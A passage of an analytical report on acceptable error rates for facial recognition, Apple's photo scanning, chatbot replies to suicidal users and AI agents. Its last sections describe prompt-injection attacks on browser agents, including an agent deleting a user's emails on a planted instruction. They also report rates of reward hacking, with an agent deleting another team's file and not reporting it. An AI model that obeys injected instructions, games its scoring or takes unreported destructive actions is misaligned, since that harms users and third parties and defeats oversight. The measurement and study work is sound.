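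The two rates differ so much because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. Suppose a share *b* of passers-by are on it, the software recognises a share *t* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The share of alerts that are false is then *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]. When *b* is very small, even a low *f* can produce more false alerts than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. The table assumes that *t* is 89%.

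| People on the watchlist per 100,000 passers-by | Share of alerts that are false at 1 in 1,000 per face | Share of alerts that are false at 1 in 270,000 per face |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (roughly the 2026 average) | 62% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 92% | 4% |
| 1 | 99% | 29% |

At the 2026 average, most alerts from a force that only just met the limit would be wrong. A force can make its alerts more reliable, without changing the software, by choosing places where wanted people are more common. At Highbury Corner on 25 August, for example, the Metropolitan Police recorded 18 confirmed true alerts among about 8,500 faces, and a false-alert rate of one in 1,000 would have meant only eight or nine false ones. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that cameras in a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but led directly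 to no arrests. The trial cost £320,000 and achieved little, although its false-alert rate per face was lower than on London's streets.

The rate per face measures an average passer-by's risk of a false alert, and officers can use the rate per alert to judge how far to trust the machine. A limit needs both, but neither rate reflects the risk to people who are far more likely than average to be falsely matched. In February 2024 the cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Someone who looks like a wanted person may set off an alert every time he passes a camera, so the average of one in 270,000 is a poor guide to his own risk.

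### What counts as a failure

The police argue that a false alert does limited harm because trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. None of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest, so the failure rate for that year was zero if a failure means a wrongful arrest.

Thompson's case shows what this definition leaves out. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The force later paid him a settlement. The Essex study also suggests that officers don't catch every error before they stop someone. Officers there rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. The software has improved greatly since then, but this could make officers more likely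 to trust it when it is wrong.

An alert can also go unchecked. Big Brother Watch observed that officers did not stop some people who set off alerts, and found that the force had sometimes recorded these matches as true. The 2026 records list about 50 alerts in a separate column for unconfirmed true matches. If all of them were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to about 2.3%, which is still low.

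The software correctly identified a larger group of people whom the police then had no reason to hold. More than a third of the 2026 alerts, about 1,050, ended in no action. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the cameras at this year's Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. The force does not count the other 79 stops as errors, though checking whether registered offenders are obeying court orders may be a good use of police time. A force that added more people to its watchlist for minor reasons could stop many more members of the public while its false-alert rate hardly changed.

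### The evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence for the cameras is the number of arrests. The 2026 records show about 1,500 by mid-October, or one for every two alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 in the year to September 2025, and more than a quarter of those arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 of the more than 2,100 people arrested between the start of 2024 and the High Court's judgment in April 2026.

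It is unclear how many of the people arrested police would have found without facial recognition, or how much later. The evidence that the technology reduces crime is weaker. In Croydon, south London, police fixed cameras to street furniture for six months, scanned over 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but it gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

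Even so, the benefit is probably large compared with the number of confirmed false alerts, since the 2026 records show about 88 arrests for each one. Someone who accepts that police should scan crowds could reasonably think this tradeoff is worthwhile. But people who object to the scanning itself count the scanning of all 4.65 million faces as a harm, which a lower error rate would not reduce.

### Apple's one in a trillion

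Apple announced its plan in August 2021. Before a phone uploaded a photo to iCloud storage, software called NeuralHash would turn the photo into a short code, designed to stay the same if someone resized or recoloured the image. The phone would compare this code with the codes of known child abuse images. Apple would not be able to read the results until an account had enough matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the account if they confirmed the matches.

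Apple expected to require 30 matches before flagging an account, which it said included "a drastic safety margin", according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Apple also promised to keep the number high enough that the chance of wrongly flagging an account never exceeded one in a trillion.

The calculation started from the error rate for a single photo. Apple found three false matches in a test of about 100 million ordinary photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with *n* photos has an average of *m* = *n* ÷ 1,000,000 false matches. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least *k* of them is roughly *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*! when *m* is small. For someone with 10,000 photos, *m* is 0.01, and requiring five matches would bring the chance below one in a trillion. Apple chose 30 because it also assumed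 that every customer had more photos than its largest real account. Under the same assumptions, requiring 30 matches keeps the chance below one in a trillion for a library of more than five million photos.

No test could directly confirm a rate of one in a trillion, so the claim rests on the doubtful assumption that errors on different photos are independent. People take many photos of the same child, pet or room, and software designed to treat similar images alike may make the same mistake about several of them. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, pointed out that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all kinds of images, and that Apple had published almost nothing about its 100 million test photos except that 500,000 were pornographic.

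A small group of unusual accounts could face a much higher risk than the average, as with Thompson and his brother. Suppose one customer's favourite subject causes false matches at a rate of one in 1,000 photos. With 10,000 photos of it, the customer would have ten false matches on average and about a one-in-four-million chance of reaching 30. That is still unlikely, but it is 250,000 times the promised limit.

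The calculation also covers only accidental matches. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of different images with the same code. An attacker could in principle have sent someone 30 harmless-looking pictures that would all match. To guard against this, Apple planned a second, independent matching program, described on the blog Educated Guesswork, that would check the photos on Apple's servers before any employee saw them. With this check and the human review, a false report to the authorities was much less likely than a wrongly flagged account.

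The high threshold also meant that someone with 29 known abuse images would have escaped detection. Apple never published an argument that one in a trillion was the right balance between missing such people and wrongly exposing an innocent customer's photos. Even with a billion accounts, that rate would mean one wrongly flagged account every thousand years, which suggests that Apple chose the number mainly to reassure people.

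Apple's extremely strict limit on accidental matches did not reassure critics, because most were more worried about deliberate misuse, which the limit did not cover. They feared that once phones could search for one kind of image, governments would make Apple search for others, such as political material. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning private photos could give data thieves new ways to attack customers and could lead to wider surveillance.

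### Whether operators should set their own limits

An operator knows its system best and can tighten a setting quickly. Both cases also show that operators sometimes choose strict standards. The Metropolitan Police keeps its cameras' failure rate far below its own limit, and Apple's target was probably stricter than any regulator would have required.

The objection is that the operator benefits from the matches while other people suffer from the mistakes. A force that wants more arrests has a reason to lower the score setting, and nobody in the crowd can refuse. The force reports that 80% of Londoners support the cameras, but as with drones, a majority can't consent for the person an officer stops. An operator that sets its own limit can also change it without asking anyone.

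In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition cameras unlawful. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not consider this use of the cameras disproportionate, and it set no maximum error rate.

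Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the London policy on similar grounds and lost in April 2026. According to the summary of the High Court's judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the newer policy has clear rules on watchlists, locations and approval. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is how many false alerts the police may cause. The ruling therefore supports the force's claim that its policy is lawful, but does not show that the policy's error limit is right.

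Parliament may soon have to consider the question. The government consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it plans to give the police specific legal powers and create an independent body that can enforce standards. The government also announced a code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias, and said the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It promised a law allowing police to use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. If forces apply this limit strictly, it should raise the base rate and so reduce the share of alerts that are false, although wanted people could be present in most of central London.

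The announcement mentions no maximum false-alert rate. The code of practice would be a natural place to set one, which would take the decision away from the forces that benefit from the arrests. Copying the current limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces would achieve little, because a force could meet it even if most of its alerts were false. A better rule would also limit the share of alerts that are false, require a force to get outside approval before lowering the score setting, and make it publish how many people it stops without taking further action.

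## Chatbots and users in crisis: rates chosen by the company

When someone tells a chatbot about a plan to end their life, the company that runs the chatbot can check the reply but usually can't see what the person did next. It therefore has to count failures by what the chatbot wrote. A police officer, by contrast, can usually find out within minutes whether a face match was wrong.

People use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for homework, recipes and code, and some also write to it when they are suicidal or losing touch with reality. No single person or service did all of this before, so ChatGPT has no predecessor to provide a baseline. Several other comparisons are possible, and they lead to very different standards.

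### Therapist, crisis line, search engine or nothing

A therapist is the most demanding comparison. Therapists know a patient's history, can notice a change in voice or appearance, and can arrange emergency care. Measuring how often they fail would require grading a large sample of therapy sessions. The therapist's standard may also be the wrong one for someone who writes to a chatbot in the middle of the night and has no therapist to call.

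Crisis lines are a closer comparison, because their staff also talk to strangers at any hour, and a supervisor could grade recorded calls to get a failure rate. But callers have already decided to ask for help, whereas a ChatGPT user may mention suicide halfway through a conversation about an exam, or only hint at it.

A much looser standard is to compare the chatbot with a search engine, so that it would pass if it made dangerous information no easier to find. That test is reasonable for requests for instructions, but it doesn't suit a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, because a chatbot can agree with him for weeks, which a list of links can't do.

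The last comparison is with no conversation at all, to see whether using the chatbot leaves people in crisis better or worse off. This is the right minimum standard, since a product that left them worse off overall would be hard to defend at any failure rate. But measuring it means following similar people with and without a chatbot, and an average benefit could hide serious harm to a few. The alternative to the chatbot also changes over time. For someone who has gradually given up friends for the chatbot, the alternative is now talking to those friends.

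A chatbot that politely answers a user's question but misses a hint of suicidal intent has failed by the standard for a therapist, though not by the standard for a search engine. OpenAI wrote its own description of a good reply, rather than adopting either standard, and measured how often its models' replies matched it.

### The October 2025 disclosure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of three problems in a given week. It also compares an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the August version. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

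| Sign of a problem | Share of weekly users | People per week | Test score before update | Test score after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people belong in more than one row. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Any group of that size includes many people in crisis, so this doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their distress.

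Small detection errors can also distort the estimates because the signs are so rare. Suppose the true share of suicidal users were 0.05%, and OpenAI's software found all of them but also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000. The reported share would be 0.15%, three times too high. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change significantly.

The company defined good behaviour in guides called taxonomies, which describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies it wants and doesn't want. With a delusional user, for example, the chatbot should be sympathetic without confirming the delusion. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. The scores in the table show how often replies complied with the taxonomies in tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations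 each. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), other AI models did the grading.

The tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score. A different model might do better on those cases even if it were no better overall.

Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies also saw an improvement, finding between 39% and 52% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, an older model. But they agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply has a right answer and clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, 75% agreement means that each of them is right about 85% of the time. A score of 91% measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, as another AI model applies them. Given the clinicians' disagreement, it can't mean that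 nine in ten of them would approve of a typical reply.

### What a 9% shortfall would mean

The updated model scored 91% on the suicide and self-harm test, so it fell short in 9% of cases. Multiplying that 9% by 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000, is not a sound way to estimate how many people a week get a reply that breaks OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, and says the error rates don't represent normal use. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the tests are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already responded badly. The new model has to recover from the earlier model's mistakes, which most real conversations don't require.

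If 5% of suicidal users have conversations as hard as those in the test, and the model fails 9% of those users and 0.1% of the rest, about 6,500 people a week would get a bad reply. If half of suicidal users had conversations that hard, about 55,000 would. OpenAI hasn't published the share of hard conversations, so an outsider can't choose between these estimates.

The score also counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with the taxonomy as a failure, whether minor or grave. That could cover anything from a clumsy answer to one that encourages harm. A failure rate that is tolerable for clumsy answers would be far too high for answers that encourage harm.

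OpenAI did measure real conversations, and estimated that the update had cut non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But it didn't publish the starting rate. A 65% cut leaves 3.5% if the old rate was 10%, and 0.35% if it was 1%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also omits the starting rate. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, which could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

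### Scores that rise and fall

The October scores did not become a minimum for later models. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 88.3% on the mental-health test, against 94.4% for the October model on the same version of the test. In early measurements from real use, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October model, but with low statistical confidence. In December, OpenAI reported 99.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

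The company then introduced a harder test, in which software plays a distressed user and adapts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that kept to its safety policies:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
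| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policies in 14.4% of replies, about six times as often as GPT-5.4. If failures were independent, 79% of ten-reply conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain at least one reply that broke them, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares would be lower. OpenAI ran the test without ChatGPT's other safeguards, which might have caught some of these replies. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

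The same document contains OpenAI's closest equivalent to a failure rate in normal use. The company replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and forecast that 0.02% of its replies, or 200,000 per billion, would break the mental-health policy, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

The forecast can't show how often the model fails people in crisis, because it gives bad replies as a share of all replies, including those to people who aren't in crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. Dividing the forecast rate by that estimate would give a failure rate of 200%, so the two measurements must cover different things. The policy also covers isolated delusions, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

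OpenAI writes that its models meet its "safety bar" but gives no number for it. The company presumably uses the bar to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so it works as a tolerable failure rate that nobody outside can check. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its own figures in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. These scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because each company wrote its own test.

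An outside test allows a fairer comparison. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide that 50 licensed clinicians had designed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. The models generally handled explicit statements of risk better than ambiguous ones, which is a reason to doubt any failure rate based mainly on explicit statements.

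### Regulators, legislators and courts

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorised any. Members discussed the evidence and monitoring that a hypothetical chatbot prescribed to adults with depression would need. They did not set a maximum rate of unsafe replies.

A company that sold such a chatbot as a treatment would probably have to go through De Novo review and propose a performance goal. But the FDA generally regulates software as a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A general chatbot can have the same conversation with a patient without being regulated as a device, as long as its maker doesn't market it as therapy.

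California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, which may include ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

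The law requires procedures but sets no failure rate. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret because it rises if more users are in crisis, if the software gets better at noticing them, or if it refers more people who aren't in crisis, such as those writing fiction. It also leaves out users in crisis whom the software missed. To calculate a failure rate, California would also need to know how many users should have been referred, which an auditor could estimate from a random sample of conversations.

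In June 2026 the state of Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the state wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, among other changes.

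Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, under which a company may not sell a dangerous product and lie about it. The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT, but their reported demands don't include a maximum failure rate. The cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, which a court can decide without setting an acceptable number of bad replies.

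OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It promised further safeguards and called for industry-wide rules. OpenAI is probably right that no chatbot will be free of failures, but that does not determine how many failures are acceptable.

OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern events before its release. The states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

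Such lawsuits may discourage companies from publishing a failure rate. If OpenAI promised that no more than one in 10,000 replies to suicidal users would be unsafe, a state could try to prove the promise false. The claim that a model is 50% better than the last one is much harder to disprove.

### Whether better information gives the company the right to choose

The best argument for letting OpenAI choose the rate is that only OpenAI has the data. It can see how often people in crisis write to ChatGPT, how the model replies, and how making the model more cautious affects other conversations. Without this data, an outsider might choose a rate that no model could meet, or one so lax that every model would pass.

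This is a good reason for OpenAI to do the measuring, but a weak reason for it to decide how much failure users should tolerate. Nuclear operators know their plants better than the NRC does, and device makers run their own trials, yet in both industries a regulator gets the data and makes the judgement. OpenAI also has this advantage partly because nobody has required it to share more.

Deaths and lawsuits give the company strong reasons to be careful, but it also has a conflict of interest when it has to choose between delaying a popular model and accepting a worse self-harm score. And if ChatGPT encourages a lonely user to see friends, the user may spend less time on ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI deliberately made the chatbot agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, though they haven't proved this.

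OpenAI also defines what counts as a failure, writes the test, builds the grader and decides whether the result is good enough. It often changes its methods, for understandable reasons, but the changes make its record hard to check. For example, it changed its forecasting method so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly test whether its earlier forecast had come true.

Outsiders can check part of this work. Besides Mpathic's test, MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes an open test of how chatbots affect people's well-being. But outside testers have to invent their conversations, and measuring how often ChatGPT fails its users requires access to real ones. A regulator would therefore need an independent auditor to grade a sample of real conversations, with strict protection for users' privacy.

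To its credit, OpenAI published the October figures voluntarily and has since reported results that make its newer models look worse. A rule that punished companies for disclosing such numbers could leave the public knowing less. It would be better to require every large chatbot company to report the same figures, calculated in the same way.

Any limit would also have to account for refusals. The easiest way to avoid a harmful reply about suicide is to send a helpline number and end the conversation. A chatbot that always did this would score almost perfectly on a test that counts only unsafe replies, but it could leave someone alone just after they had admitted, perhaps for the first time, that they wanted to die. But a warm and attentive chatbot may deepen an unhealthy attachment or delay a call to someone who can help in person. The evidence isn't good enough to say which harm is greater.

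A regulator would therefore need one limit for dangerous replies and another for needless refusals, much as a facial recognition rule has to cover both false alerts and missed matches. OpenAI already tests for both kinds of error and reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessors on each. People who have been through a crisis should have some say in how to balance the two. Researchers could adapt the FDA's survey method for weight-loss devices to ask these people how many unwanted helpline messages they would accept to prevent one dangerous reply.

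## AI agents: attack and error rates without an agreed limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending emails. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a user's files before anyone has checked its output, whereas a chatbot's bad reply mostly does harm through the person who reads it.

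People already do much of the work given to AI agents, such as answering email, filing expenses and fixing software, so an employer could measure how often people make mistakes and require an agent to do no worse. Other failures have no such baseline. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The instructions may be in white text on a white background, which a human assistant would never see.

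The closest human equivalent is phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into doing what the sender wants. A company could measure how often its staff fall for fake emails, but that rate would be a poor limit for agents. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many, and an attacker can rehearse it in private. Employees differ from each other, and one who spots the trick can warn the rest.

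### One browser agent, three releases

Anthropic has published attack rates for its browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome, since the agent's first trial. The agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes Anthropic's August 2025 trial, for which the company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. All the tests used an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts mostly without the user's approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the agent read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's emails without asking.

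Anthropic considered 11.2% too high for a general release. It limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers and blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services. It wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before offering the agent more widely. Willison (2025), a software developer, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

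By November the attack success rate was close to 1%, but on a different test. Anthropic now used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that reached its Opus 4.5 model, 7.6% succeeded with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", but it opened the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan.

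The general release followed in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the company's original test still succeeded against its newer models, so it replaced that test with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. Some attacks still succeeded against Fable 5 with every safeguard running, but only in low-severity scenarios.

| Release | Test | Success before safeguards | Success with safeguards |
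|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 1,000 subscribers | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: all Max subscribers | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment (Opus 4.5) | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers (Opus 5) | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026: every paid plan | The same test (Fable 5) | Not given | 0.3% |

Anthropic wrote that its defences gave it the confidence to release the agent generally. None of its three announcements named the rate it would have considered low enough. Its decisions suggest that it considered 11.2% too high for release to everyone and 1.4% tolerable for its Max subscribers, but an outsider can't tell whether it would have held the product back at 3%.

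The attack success rate also fell while use of the agent grew. If the tests were comparable, the drop from 11.2% to 0.3% would make each attack about 37 times less likely to succeed. But if more than about 37,000 people used the agent as heavily as the 1,000 in the trial, and met attacks as often, more attacks would be expected to succeed than during the trial. The general release also changed the default so that software approves actions it classifies as safe without asking the user.

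### Why one model has several attack rates

Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4% in November 2025 with the best safeguards of the time. When Anthropic later tried the newer attacks on it with safeguards from that month, 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and how the model ran, which may explain part of the gap, but stronger attacks are probably the main cause. Unlike the failure rate of a pump in a nuclear plant, an agent's attack rate can rise because someone has studied the system. A limit on that rate therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the attacks and someone keeps them up to date.

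The attack success rate also depends on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, has at least four published attack success rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives that figure per attempt, and 0.5% with safeguards on. Anthropic's safety advice to users gives less than 0.08%, from an internal test that combines known techniques. On a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt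 injection*. All four can be correct because they measure different attacks and different defences. A company required to stay below 1% could pass or fail depending on which rate the regulator chose.

Opus 5 did much better, with a rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's test and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Attackers might still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The browser test also doesn't measure the risk from kinds of attack that the testers hadn't thought of.

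OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that its models resist, which makes the same kind of result sound better. In October 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's rules, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads. Cross (2026) argues in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the figure for indirect attacks matters more for agents. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Two months earlier, 3.77% of them, or about one in 27, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

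These figures can't be ranked against Anthropic's, because each company chose its own attacks. VentureBeat found, for example, that OpenAI's April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of setting and used attacks that were already known. Google's models are easier to compare through outside tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's measure of indirect prompt injection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the weakest, and attackers with 15 attempts broke it 94.3% of the time.

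TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often a working agent comes across an attack.

### Many steps and many attempts

An agent may take a hundred actions to finish one task, so even a small error rate per step can matter. If each step succeeds with probability *r* and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *r*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. That rises to 90% if the per-step rate is 99.9%, and to 99% if it is 99.99%.

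In practice, steps are rarely independent. Errors cluster when an agent has misunderstood a task, so fewer tasks are spoiled than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 1% of its steps wrong, which is 100 errors. About 63 tasks will contain at least one error if the errors are spread at random, but only ten will if the errors come ten to a task. An agent can also notice and correct a mistake, so one wrong step need not ruin the result. But an early mistake that goes unnoticed can make later steps fail.

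For attacks, the matching formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts. A success rate of 1% sounds low, but with 100 independent attempts an attacker would get through 63% of the time. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, make it possible to check the formula:

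| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred. This is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are hard to attack by almost any method, so attackers soon break the easy ones and then make little progress. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface show the same pattern. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

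This is reassuring for a user whose agent is in one of the resistant situations, but less so for everyone else, because a real attacker can look for situations that are easier to attack. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so they could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

An attacker can also repeat an attack across many victims. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a page containing a malicious instruction that has a 1% chance of working on each. The expected number of hijacked agents is 100. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, so the actual number may be close to zero or close to 10,000, depending on whether the instruction works on that model.

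A low success rate per attempt can also produce many successful attacks. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do something harmful, and 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Regulators would therefore need to decide whether a limit applies to each attempt, to each situation after many attempts, or to each user over a year.

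One widely quoted figure for agents uses a success rate that would be far too low for most work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The 50% level is a measuring convention. A model's success rate usually falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on very long ones, and the halfway point is the easiest to locate accurately. Testers would need far more runs to find the point where a model succeeds 99% of the time, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the estimate.

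The length of task a model can handle can depend heavily on the reliability required. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task and is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. It would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. Whether 50% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer with a good automatic test can discard the failed half of an agent's work and lose little but time, whereas a company that lets an agent pay invoices can't simply discard a payment sent to the wrong account.

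### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Agents also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. In reward hacking, an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies whoever or whatever scores the work, without doing the job as intended. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The cheating test covers 20 models, of which these are a selection:

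| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team, a third party, was still using, and finished without filing a report.

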